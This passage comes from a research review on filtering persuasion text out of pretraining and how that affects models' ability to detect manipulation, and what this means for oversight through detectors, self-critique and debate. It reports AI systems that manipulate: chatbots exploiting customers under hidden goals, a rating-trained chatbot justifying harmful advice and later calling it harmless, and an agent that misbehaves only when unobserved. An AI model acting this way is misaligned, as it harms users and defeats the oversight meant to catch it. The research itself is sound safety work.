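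The strictest toxicity filter on C4 lowered AUROC by an average of 4.6 points in Longpre and colleagues' models. A drop of that size here would cancel about a quarter of DeBERTa's advantage over word counts.

That advantage also depends on having enough labelled examples. When Jiang and colleagues trained DeBERTa on 824 replies, it scored 61.1% on replies with an openly stated goal, compared with 88.9% when trained on the full set. So DeBERTa needed thousands of labelled replies to do this task well, whatever it had learned about persuasion in pretraining.

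On an easier test, where detectors had to pick out exploitative pushes from all kinds of replies, those using only word counts reached about 84% to 86%, and fine-tuned models that also read the message reached about 94% to 97%. A filtered model could therefore lose a lot of persuasion knowledge and still do well on this test.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be unreliable. In a mixture where 9.1% of replies were exploitative, the best detector caught 67% of the exploitative replies, and about a third of the replies it flagged were not exploitative.

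### Why did the judges do so badly?

The models given only instructions did worse than a method based on word counts. Phi-4 and two other small open models scored below 55%, so they had almost no ability to detect manipulation for filtering to remove. Prabhumoye and colleagues' toxicity experiments had the same problem.

But these models may be better at detecting manipulation than their scores suggest. The labels came from two models that also worked from instructions, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, both older than GPT-5.4-mini. Two people independently checked 300 of the replies, and where they agreed, the labels matched their judgment 96% of the time.

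The labelling models were much larger than the weakest judges. One of their prompts named the company's goal, and another had them assess the reply sentence by sentence, whereas the judges answered one broad question about the whole reply. Much of the judges' failure may therefore come from how the researchers asked and what they left out, and better instructions might fix some of it. The strongest models of late 2026 are also far more capable than any of these judges and might do better even with the same question.

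### Checking a judge against experts and ordinary people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) checked a model judge more directly. The researchers ran experiments on health, finance and public policy with 10,101 people, about two-thirds of whom talked to an AI model that was trying to influence them. The judge then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency.

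In one check of the judge, the researchers collected clear examples and counterexamples of each cue, labelled by two to five professors who study manipulation and related subjects. The judge agreed with the professors 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of those it reported were correct.

The other check used difficult cases. For each cue, the researchers took up to 100 responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so the set contained no obviously innocent ones. An updated judge and two non-experts then labelled these responses. Against the non-experts' labels, the judge's accuracy was only 57.3% and its precision was 69.9%.

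The lower figures would be a poor guide to everyday use, where most responses are clearly innocent, and they may not reflect mistakes by the judge. When experts labelled a few of the difficult cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the ordinary raters was −0.046, slightly worse than chance.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge applies a more stable definition of manipulation than ordinary raters do. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and 0.15 is itself close to chance, although such measures tend to be low when nearly all the cases are of one kind. But if experts and ordinary people really disagree this much about borderline cases, no detector could satisfy both.

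### Everyday talk, long conversations and hidden aims

Detectors can also fail by labelling too many conversations as manipulative. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected conversations between people in online videos and tested models on dialogues that three trained raters had labelled unanimously. About 70% of these dialogues were manipulative, partly because the researchers had searched for suspicious ones.

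Given only instructions, GPT-5 Chat classified 70.9% of dialogues correctly, barely more than it would have by flagging all of them as manipulative. It missed fewer than 6% of the manipulative dialogues but flagged about 85% of the non-manipulative ones. On courtroom dialogues, it instead missed 54% of the manipulative ones, although 93.5% of its flags were correct.

GPT-5 Chat's threshold for flagging manipulation seems to have been too low for everyday talk and too high for lawyers, though only AUROC scores could confirm this. A lack of knowledge about tactics does not explain this pattern well.

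Fine-tuning helped here too. Gao and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-Mini, a much smaller model, on labelled dialogues, made-up variations of those dialogues, and explanations from a larger model. It classified 81.2% of dialogues correctly and flagged only 23% of the non-manipulative ones, although it missed 17% of the manipulative ones.

They also give examples of mistakes the same small model made after a different kind of training. It wrongly detected guilt-tripping in a confused but harmless exchange about a visit, because the speakers changed the subject abruptly and used emotional language. It also judged a film speech not manipulative, though a character in it appeals to shared identity and survival to justify a sacrifice. The model's explanation listed emotional manipulation and gaslighting among the things it had checked for, so it had evidently learned the terms but didn't recognise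 this case.

Longer conversations pose another problem, because manipulation can build up gradually. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models each hold 1,000 four-turn conversations with a simulated user, and a judge scored the conversations for 15 manipulation strategies. Vague answers and reframing of the problem were more common early on, invented facts and false claims of authority were concentrated in the middle, and emotional blackmail came mainly at the end. A detector that reads one message at a time would miss this progression. The judge also read the models' private reasoning. A detector may not have access to that reasoning, and would probably do worse without it.

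Jiang and colleagues tested hidden aims directly by asking whether a push came from the company's goal or from the model's own preference. Fine-tuned detectors reached an AUROC of 94.9% when the company stated its goal openly to the chatbot. When the company told the chatbot to hide the goal, their AUROC fell to 61.2%, and to 53.3% on models they hadn't been trained on. Two people who judged a sample of 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time.

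A detector trained on replies with hidden goals scored about 95% on new replies of the same kind, but only 57.9% on replies with open goals. It had probably learned to recognize the neutral style required by the instruction to hide the goal, rather than to infer the goal itself. Exploitation was easier to detect than the goal behind it. Detectors trained only on replies with open goals still distinguished exploitative pushes from other pushes when the goal was hidden, with an AUROC of about 90%.

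### How much do people agree?

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with kappa or alpha, which are both 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students labelled conversations among several people. For *CLAIM* (2025), annotators identified the manipulative techniques in courtroom dialogues.

| Question | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
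| Does the reply push an option? | Jiang and colleagues | 0.90 |
| Does it exploit the customer's situation? | Jiang and colleagues | 0.69 |
| Is this dialogue manipulative? | Gao and colleagues | 0.52 |
| Is this group conversation manipulative? | *SELF-PERCEPT* | 0.43 |
| Which techniques does this dialogue contain? | *CLAIM* | 0.41 |

People agree well on whether a text is pushing something and much less on whether it is manipulative. This disagreement limits a detector's measured accuracy. Suppose that half the texts are manipulative and that raters make independent mistakes, equally often in both directions. Each rater is then right with probability (1 + √κ) / 2, where κ is the kappa between raters. If κ is 0.52, each rater is right 86% of the time, so a perfect detector scored against one rater would appear wrong 14% of the time. Scoring it against the majority of three raters would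 raise its measured accuracy to about 95%.

Labeling errors also make detectors look more alike than they are. Under the same assumptions, scoring against one rater multiplies any difference in accuracy by √κ. If filtering lowered a model's true accuracy by 5 points, we would measure a drop of only 3.6 points.

Some disagreements between raters are about what counts as manipulation, but the calculation assumes that each text has a right answer which raters sometimes miss. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studied AI systems trying to influence one another, human annotators rejected around a third of a model scorer's manipulation labels, compared with about a fifth of its labels for five other persuasion techniques. For example, the scorer counted reframing a finding as manipulation, and more knowledge of tactics would not settle whether it should.

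People may also be least reliable at detecting manipulation when it works on them. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), language models rewrote flawed arguments to make them more emotional. People's F1 score for identifying the type of flaw was 14.5% lower on the rewritten arguments than on the originals. They did worse when they perceived fear or sadness in an argument than when they perceived enjoyment. A detector trained on their labels could learn to make the same mistakes.

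Researchers often leave out cases whose labels are disputed. Gao and colleagues used only video dialogues with unanimous labels, and Jiang and colleagues used only replies that received the same label from both labelling models. This makes the scores more trustworthy but the tests easier than real use. It may also hide a filter's effect, because disputed cases probably include much of the subtle manipulation that would be hardest for a filtered model to detect.

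Tracking whether people change their minds avoids the need for labels, but it measures influence rather than manipulation. Of the nine detection scores that Shen and colleagues tried, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was just 0.14. When they asked GPT-4o to predict a person's new belief from the conversation and the person's starting belief, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.46. A detector that predicts belief change could be useful, but it would miss failed manipulation and flag honest arguments that succeed.

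### Missing knowledge or missing context?

Detectors make some mistakes because they haven't learned a tactic and others because they lack the facts of the case. Filtering should mainly increase the first kind.

Jiang and colleagues showed why context matters by pairing replies with the opposite customer message, so that a customer short of money became one with plenty. For 4,226 replies, this changed whether the reply counted as exploitative. A detector that read only the reply could do no better than chance, however much persuasion text it had seen in pretraining. DeBERTa, which read both the message and the reply, was right 96.1% of the time. Many of the new pairs read unnaturally, but on the natural ones it was still right 93.7% of the time.

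Detectors make similar errors when they can't see someone's aims or check a claim, such as a hotel's statement that it has only two rooms left. The students who labelled conversations for *SELF-PERCEPT* had particular trouble with accusations, denials and feigned innocence, where the right label often depends on what someone actually did.

Errors on unfamiliar tactics look more like missing knowledge. In Jiang and colleagues' study, chatbots responded differently to each customer weakness. They promised anxious customers relief, told customers short of money that spending was a saving or an investment, and offered to be someone isolated customers could rely on. Detectors trained on three weaknesses and tested on the fourth had an AUROC of 73.0%, compared with 84.0% for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering all four. Leaving a whole family of chatbots out of the training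 data lowered AUROC by only 1.4 points.

Those detectors lacked labelled examples, not pretraining text, so this is indirect evidence about filtering. But when a tactic is missing from the labelled examples, a detector has to rely more on what it learned in pretraining. A persuasion filter would therefore probably weaken detection most for new tactics, and a test that used only familiar ones could miss the effect.

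Filtering may also make a model more likely to confuse sympathy with pressure. DeBERTa missed 28.6% of the open models' exploitative replies to customers short of money, but 10.4% of those to customers who said money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest that kind and exploitative replies share most of their words because both mention the customer's problem. For example, "I know money is tight" can introduce honest advice or a reason to buy today. A model that has read about how people exploit hardship should be better at telling the two apart.

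The two kinds of error can overlap, because a detector has to identify which facts matter. A filtered model could process the fact that a customer is short of money and still miss that a salesperson might take advantage of it. More context would then help the filtered model less than the unfiltered one. But when the necessary facts are missing, both models should fail equally often, and a test made up mostly of such cases would make filtering look harmless.

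## Can detection be kept or restored without restoring the skill?

Several techniques might restore a model's ability to detect manipulation after filtering has weakened it, but any that restore its knowledge of persuasion may also restore its skill at persuading. Nobody appears to have tried these techniques on a model with persuasion knowledge filtered out, and most of the evidence comes from studies of toxic text, biology and harmful requests.

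### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the filtered model on messages that people have labelled as manipulative or innocent. This may help, although similar training did not close the gap in toxicity detection in Longpre and colleagues' study. Even general fine-tuning seems to help a little. When Wang and colleagues trained their models on 150,000 examples of instructions and answers, every model became better at recognising toxic comments, including the one that had seen no Reddit text.

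Whether labelled examples would also teach manipulation depends on what the developer trains the model to predict. Training it to predict only the label never rewards it for writing a manipulative message, but training it to predict the message as well gives it practice at manipulation. A small amount of training can change how a model behaves. By training a model on about 1,000 arguments, Chang and colleagues more than doubled how often it tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories.

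Broad knowledge seems harder to restore than a habit. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, but the models still knew less about the subject than the unfiltered model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller models on Wikipedia without its biology articles. These models needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model.

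Sets of labelled examples are usually far smaller. The 5,252 replies that Jiang and colleagues used to train their detectors would total about a million tokens at 200 tokens each. If persuasion knowledge returns as slowly as biology knowledge, a set of that size would restore little of the skill that filtering removed, or of the background knowledge a detector needs for tactics missing from the examples. But persuasion knowledge may return faster because it relies less on precise facts.

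### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

A developer could instead leave the model as it is and supply the missing knowledge whenever it has to judge a message. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea for biology with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on scientific abstracts. They designed the questions to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. According to EleutherAI's summary of the paper, the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts and did almost as well as the unfiltered model with them.

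If anyone can download a model, users can give it the text that filtering removed, which is a weakness. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit for a company that controls access to its model, because it could offer a database of sensitive knowledge to trusted users only. Similarly, a developer could put a manual on manipulation in the detector's prompt and leave it out of the chatbot's.

The manual would probably also make the model better at manipulation while it stayed in the prompt, and a user could paste the same manual into the chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues found a partial defence in circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The trained models resisted answering the biology questions even when given the abstract, though fine-tuning them on biology first overcame the defence. A developer could use circuit breaking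 on the chatbot but not on the detector, which must be able to reason about manipulation.

The biology test was also easier than detection, because the abstract contained the answer. A definition of guilt-tripping does not settle whether a particular message is guilt-tripping. Research on manipulation has not isolated how much definitions help. In the tests for *MentalManip* (2024), a collection of labelled conversations, the prompts defined 11 techniques before asking which ones a conversation contained, but gave no definitions when asking whether a conversation was manipulative at all. The step-by-step prompts in *SELF-PERCEPT* follow the same pattern.

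The evidence about examples is better. *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024) compared four kinds of prompt on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. Labelled examples combined with step-by-step reasoning worked best. Without examples, GPT-4o did worse when prompted to reason step by step than when asked only for an answer. It tended to treat neutral or vague replies as signs of manipulation, and the study suggests that reasoning amplified this misconception. Examples may therefore help by showing a model what does and doesn't count as manipulation.

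Telling a model what to look for can also help. In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) had models consider what the speakers were trying to achieve before judging the conversation, and the models missed considerably fewer cases of manipulation. But all these models had ordinary pretraining, and a filtered model might be worse at working out a manipulator's intentions. A prompt also covers only the tactics somebody thought to include.

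### Deleting, rewriting or tagging a scam

Developers could also keep some of what the filter would remove, but change how it appears in the pretraining text. Suppose the collection contains this text message:

"Mum, my phone broke so I'm using a friend's. My rent is due today and I can't get into my bank. Can you send £900? Don't ring, the speaker isn't working."

Under deletion, the model never trains on the message. Under rewriting, it might train on this instead:

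"Scammers often pretend to be your son or daughter with a new phone number. They say they need the money today so that you act before you can check. They also give you a reason not to ring, because you might realise from their voice that they aren't your child."

Tagging keeps the original message but adds special markers to show that the text may be unsafe. At one marker for every 20 tokens, a message of this length would contain about two.

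The rewritten version explains why the broken speaker matters but gives the model no practice at writing the scam. The tagged version gives it that practice and teaches it to associate such messages with the marker, but doesn't explain what is wrong with them.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested these approaches for harmful text in general, using models of 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Another language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain their risks. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why, and into "moral education" articles about why the request is wrong.

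The researchers then fine-tuned each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Afterward, nearly all the models refused almost every harmful request. To see whether the refusals would last, they fine-tuned the models again on harmless math problems and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carried out.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
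|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues suggest that the model trained only on the safest pages did worst because its training data contained no harmful patterns, so it had not learned how to respond to them. That would support the worry about persuasion filters, but these figures measure compliance with harmful requests, not detection. A model could refuse more often without being better at recognising harm, particularly after training on thousands of refusals.

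Another of their tests comes closer to measuring detection. They gave the models 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, and the safety-trained model did not refuse noticeably more of them, so it was not simply refusing everything on a sensitive subject. But recognising a request for help with a scam is easier than recognising a scam message written as if from your son.

Rewriting would turn examples of manipulation into warnings, which explain the tactics without giving much practice at them. But detecting manipulation also requires knowing how manipulative messages sound, so a developer would want the rewritten text to quote them. Maini and colleagues told their rewriting model to make every sentence safe on its own. This rule would do little to limit quotations from the scam, because each sentence in it is harmless alone.

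### What the tag adds

Maini and colleagues inserted their tag at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages and never in safe ones. The model learned to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives to the tag is a rough measure of how harmful the preceding text is.

They used this probability to steer the model's writing. At each step, the model generates several possible continuations. The procedure discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest. With tagging and this procedure, the attack success rate fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tag only during fine-tuning.

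A developer could use the same probability as a detection score by giving the model a stranger's message and flagging it if the tag became likely enough. The developer would need no separate detector, but the model would still have trained on the original manipulative text and could have learned to write it. Wang and colleagues make this objection to marking harmful text in general. Anyone who can download the model can turn off the steering or use the marker to ask for harmful text.

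Sam and colleagues used the same rewritten pages, refusals and tags, and found that linear probes separated safe from harmful web pages better when models saw this material earlier in training, especially with tags. Models trained on safe text throughout gave results like those of models that saw the material late. The benefit of earlier exposure also appeared after the models had learned to follow instructions.

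However, the tags and the test labels came from versions of the same scoring rubric, so the probes may partly measure how well the models learned that rubric, including its mistakes. If a rubric for manipulation did not distinguish sympathy from pressure, tagging would teach the model the same error, and a test based on the rubric would mark that error as correct.

The best time to introduce the new material may differ for detection and behaviour. Under ordinary sampling, models that got it 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the least likely to comply with harmful prompts when tested straight after pretraining. Introducing it from the start worked best for the probes and usually for steering with the tag. A developer might therefore want to introduce tags from the start in a model that will serve as a detector, but later in a chatbot that won't be steered with them.

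### Reading manipulation without learning to write it

Wang and colleagues separated learning to understand toxic text from learning to produce it. They kept toxic tokens in the training text, so the model could use them to predict what comes next, but they didn't reward it for predicting the toxic tokens themselves. If an insult precedes a calm reply, for example, the model has to make some sense of the insult to predict the reply.

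In ordinary training, the penalty for a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave it, so the model learns to make the token more likely. The experiments tested two changes to the penalty for toxic tokens. Masking sets it to zero. Unlikelihood training changes it to −log(1 − *p*), which pushes the model away from writing them. A toxic token with a probability of 50% then has a penalty of 0.69, while one with a probability of 1% has a penalty of only 0.01.

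Models trained with masking or unlikelihood training recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same Reddit posts, and wrote much less toxic text. This was still true after they had learned to follow instructions. As the amount of toxic training text increased, masking continued to improve recognition and increased toxic writing much less than normal training did. Unlikelihood training, however, made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts.

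In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors, treating the authors' names as the tokens not to write. After normal training, the model used a name in 34.3% of its answers. Masking cut this to 4.1% and unlikelihood training to 1.5%. Both methods preserved most of the knowledge, though the share of fully correct answers fell from 28.2% to 20.8% with masking and 22.3% with unlikelihood training. A model not trained on the facts got 3.5% fully correct.

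This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn to recognise something without learning to produce it. But Rathi and Radford's token filtering, which included similar masking, left their smallest models much worse at telling two medical subjects apart. One possible reason is that they filtered throughout pretraining, whereas Wang and colleagues changed only the final stage, when the model already understood ordinary language well.

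Whether masking manipulative text works would also depend on what follows the text. If someone posts the message about the rent on a forum and others explain the trick, the model can learn from their replies, but if the message stands alone, masking leaves the model nothing to learn from. A developer would have to decide which words to mask, which is hard because almost any of the scam's words could appear in a genuine message from a son.

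### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Another approach is to let the model learn everything but store the sensitive part separately. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) did this by controlling which parameters learn from which text. In training, a gradient gives the direction and size of the change each parameter needs to reduce the model's error. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that text about viruses, for example, might change only a small, chosen part of the network. Setting that part to zero after training should remove most of what the model learned about viruses.

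The method can work even when the labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of a model's activations. Tokens they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", also became associated with that dimension, an effect they call absorption. Once part of the network is useful for a subject, it helps the model predict similar unlabeled text, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

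Absorption would be valuable for manipulation, where reliable labels are scarce. Shilov and colleagues measured it by training a small model on English and Spanish stories and confining the labelled Spanish to a few parameters. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they switched those parameters off, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from just under a million tokens. But Spanish has its own vocabulary and manipulation mostly does not, so knowledge of manipulation might leak much more into the rest of the model.

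A version of the model with the knowledge switched on could serve as the detector, while a version with it switched off talked to users. The detector would need a good command of the subject. When Shilov and colleagues strictly confined biology knowledge to the switchable part of a 254-million-parameter model, the version with biology switched on was only as good at the subject as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power. Looser confinement raised this to 70%, but with biology switched off, that model still had as much biology knowledge as an ordinary model trained with 12% of the computing power, compared with about 5% for a filtered model.

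*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) is newer and reports a better result. Its method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. Training text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared parameters. In tests with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, a model with a module on predicted text on that subject about as well as a model trained with such text. With the module off, it did about as badly as a model trained without such text. One training run replaced five separate ones, and the results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

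They also tried a simpler alternative: training a model on filtered text, then training a small add-on, called an adapter, on each removed subject. This worked about as well as the modules when every document had a correct label, but the modules did much better with only half the labels. With the modules switched off, the model was as good at the removed subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 60% of its training. The figure for filtering and adapters was 85%.

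*Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to confine memorised passages, with less success. The model became worse in general even before the researchers removed anything, and removing the confined part did further damage. Shilov and colleagues' method slowed learning of general knowledge by only about 5%. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, not how well they performed tasks, and did not test whether the separation survives later training on instructions or human ratings.

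Later training is especially important for manipulation, because a chatbot can learn to manipulate from ratings after pretraining. Cloud and colleagues found some limited evidence that routing could help at that stage too. They trained an agent to move around a grid with one good square and one bad square. The trainer could see which square the agent reached in only some of the rounds. With ordinary rewards, the agent avoided the bad square when the trainer could see, but headed for it when it was nearby and the trainer couldn't see. They then routed what the agent learned about each square to a separate module and relied on the module for the good square. This worked as well with 5% of rounds visible as other methods did with 30%. But someone still has to identify some of the bad behaviour, and raters often fail to notice when a chatbot manipulates them.

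Developers could also monitor a module for signs that the model is using the capability stored there. Cloud and colleagues suggest watching for strong activity in this confined part of the network. For manipulation, developers would have to check whether the module also became active when the model read a warning about scams.

### Comparing the remedies

None of these effects has a direct test for manipulation, so the table gives the most likely outcome for each remedy.

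| Remedy | Detection | Skill at manipulation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Better, mostly for tactics in the examples | Little change if the model predicts only labels | Weak on new tactics |
| Manual or examples in the prompt | Better for the tactics covered | Returns while the text is in the prompt | Users can supply the same text |
| Rewriting | Keeps explanations but loses much of the original wording | Some understanding, little practice | Depends on the quality of the rewriting |
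| Tagging | Better, with a built-in score | Mostly stays | Anyone with the model's parameters can ignore the tag |
| Masking | Better where useful text follows the manipulation | Much less than with ordinary training | Needs labels for individual words or sentences |
| Switchable module | Close to an unfiltered model when on | Close to a filtered model when off | Knowledge may leak into shared parameters |

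Masking is the only one of these methods meant to separate recognition from production within a single model. A switchable module keeps the two together and lets the developer choose where to use them. With the module on, the model could practise manipulation as well as detect it, but this matters less if that version only gives scores and never talks to users. The developer would also have to protect the full model, because anyone who obtained it could switch the module on.

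A developer could combine these approaches by confining real examples of manipulation to a module and keeping rewritten warnings in the training text for the shared parameters. The chatbot would run without the module, so it would learn what common tactics do to people but get little training in using them. The detector would run with the module and draw on both the warnings and the examples. This would work only if the labels could separate manipulation from warnings that quote it, which has been difficult for small classifiers.

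## How much would a weaker detector harm oversight?

A developer can filter persuasion text out of a chatbot's pretraining data and use a second model with ordinary pretraining to check the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's own ability to detect manipulation would then hardly matter, because nobody would rely on it. This answers much of the worry about persuasion filters. But a second model costs money and brings its own risks, and some oversight methods use the same model to write replies and check them.

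### Keeping the detector unfiltered

An unfiltered detector as capable as the chatbot would need a second pretraining run, unless one run could produce both versions, as with switchable modules. At first, a developer could avoid the second run by using an older model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, call it natural to train each new model with the previous generation as its judge. (RLAIF means training on ratings from an AI instead of from people.) When a developer first introduces a filter, the previous generation is unfiltered and can serve as the detector. But by the third filtered generation, the newest unfiltered model is three generations behind the chatbot. Its knowledge would also be out of date, and Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse on tests from years further from their pretraining text.

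The detector might not have to be as capable as the chatbot. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, a fine-tuned DeBERTa detected exploitative replies far better than newer models prompted with instructions. A small unfiltered classifier takes little compute to run and may be good enough for sales chats. It would be less useful when the chatbot's work is difficult. For example, detecting that a summary of a drug trial leaves out the unfavourable results requires understanding the trial.

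An unfiltered detector also knows how to manipulate people. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed leading models to persuade a simulated user of various claims, from harmless facts to incitements to violence. Many of the models often tried, even on harmful topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, tried to persuade a simulated user to join ISIS. The risk is greatest if the detector writes explanations as well as returning scores, because the explanations could mislead the people who decide whether to trust the chatbot.

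Another advantage of a separate detector is that it makes different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more pairs of models agree than their accuracy would predict. All nine judge models they tested gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

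A detector whose training text was filtered like the chatbot's would probably resemble the chatbot more than an unfiltered detector would. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so even an unfiltered detector could make some of the same mistakes as the chatbot.

The difference between a filtered chatbot and an unfiltered detector could also undermine the filter if the chatbot is trained on the detector's verdicts. In 12 pairings, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more on tasks where the two differed more. The chatbot might similarly learn some of what the filter removed, which could help it either avoid manipulating people or manipulate them.

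### When a model checks its own work

In self-critique, a model reviews and corrects its own answer, so there is no separate detector to leave unfiltered. Even unfiltered models can be bad at self-critique after training on users' ratings. Williams and colleagues let a chatbot trained this way reason privately before it replied, but this almost never stopped it from giving harmful advice. The chatbot usually reasoned that the advice was good for the user, for example that a recovering addict needed a small dose of methamphetamine to keep his job. When the researchers later asked it to justify harmful replies, it described them as harmless.

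These observations come from reading examples, not counting them. They suggest that training on ratings can distort a model's judgement of its own behaviour even when the model knows plenty about persuasion. A developer could avoid this by using a copy of the model from before that training to review the behaviour. If the model was filtered, however, the copy would have the same gap in its knowledge.

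Debate has a similar problem. Two models, often copies of the same model, argue in front of a judge, who decides which is right. Each is supposed to point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would miss. Copies of a filtered model might both fail to notice that an argument is manipulative.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic is useful. One model solved programming or logic problems, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, was 7 to 16 percentage points higher with a critic than when the judge heard only from the model defending its own solution. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

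The critic helped only when it could classify solutions better than the judge could alone, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But if the same holds for manipulation, a developer with only one unfiltered model should consider using it as the critic, because a filtered critic would have little to add for any judge. An unfiltered critic could show even a filtered judge how a message exploits guilt. This could take little compute, since a single critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. However, a judge can't test a claim of guilt-tripping the way it can check a critic's counterexample by running a program.

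Filtered debaters may be less of a problem when the judges are people, since people bring their own knowledge of persuasion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true and a false statement about little-known science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. It did not improve when they heard only one model argue for either the true or the false statement. Filtering might help these judges further by making the debaters less skilled at misleading them.

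Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall could be chance. Using panels of three to seven models did not significantly improve accuracy. When copies of one model discussed a case, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Adding more copies of a filtered detector would therefore be a poor substitute for adding a different model.

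Debate may help even a judge with little knowledge, if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) suggests that it is, having found that models argued most persuasively for positions they believed. But models sometimes produced more elaborate and better arguments when arguing against their beliefs, so a judge can't treat the quality of an argument as a sign that the model believes it.

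### Four ways to combine the models

Longpre and colleagues' toxicity results allow a rough estimate of what a weaker detector would cost. Suppose the harm that gets past a detector is proportional to

(how often the writing model produces toxic text) × (how often the detector makes an error),

with both quantities set to 1 for unfiltered models.

On the Pile, the strictest filter (threshold 0.3) cut toxic generation by 31% and raised the detector's ranking errors by 21%. Filtering both models gives 0.69 × 1.21, or about 0.83, compared with 1 for filtering neither. The table includes the same calculation for C4.

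| Writing model | Detector | Undetected harm, Pile | Undetected harm, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Filtered | Unfiltered | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Filtered | Filtered | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Unfiltered | Filtered | 1.21 | 1.41 |

Filtering only the writing model is clearly best. Filtering the detector too loses almost half of the benefit on the Pile and over a third on C4, but is still better than filtering neither. On the Pile, the detector's errors would have to rise by 45% to cancel out the drop in toxic generation.

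A very light filter, with a threshold of 0.95 on the Pile, does worse. Filtering both models gives 1.01, because toxic generation hardly falls while errors rise by 3%. The strictest filter isn't clearly the best either, since a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.82.

A developer could end up in the last row of the table by accident, though it looks like a choice nobody would make. This would happen if a filtered detector were checking a filtered chatbot, and training on ratings had brought the chatbot's manipulation back to the level of an unfiltered one.

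These estimates depend on several assumptions. They use ranking errors, which combine misses with false alarms, but only misses leave harm undetected. If scores are bell-shaped and the false alarm rate is 5%, as in the earlier illustration, the filter raises the average miss rate on the Pile from about 48% to 54%. Undetected harm with both models filtered is then 0.78 instead of 0.83.

Multiplying the two quantities also assumes that the detector misses the same share of toxic text whichever model wrote it. A filtered model might write blatant abuse less often but still make subtly toxic remarks, which are harder to detect. If the detector had the same blind spots as the filtered model, it would miss even more.

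The biggest assumption is that filtering affects manipulation as it affects toxicity. Models can learn to manipulate from ordinary writing and from ratings, so a persuasion filter might reduce manipulation by much less than 31%. If it reduced manipulation by 15% and increased errors by 21%, filtering both models would be slightly worse than filtering neither (0.85 × 1.21 ≈ 1.03).

### How a small loss can change what training rewards

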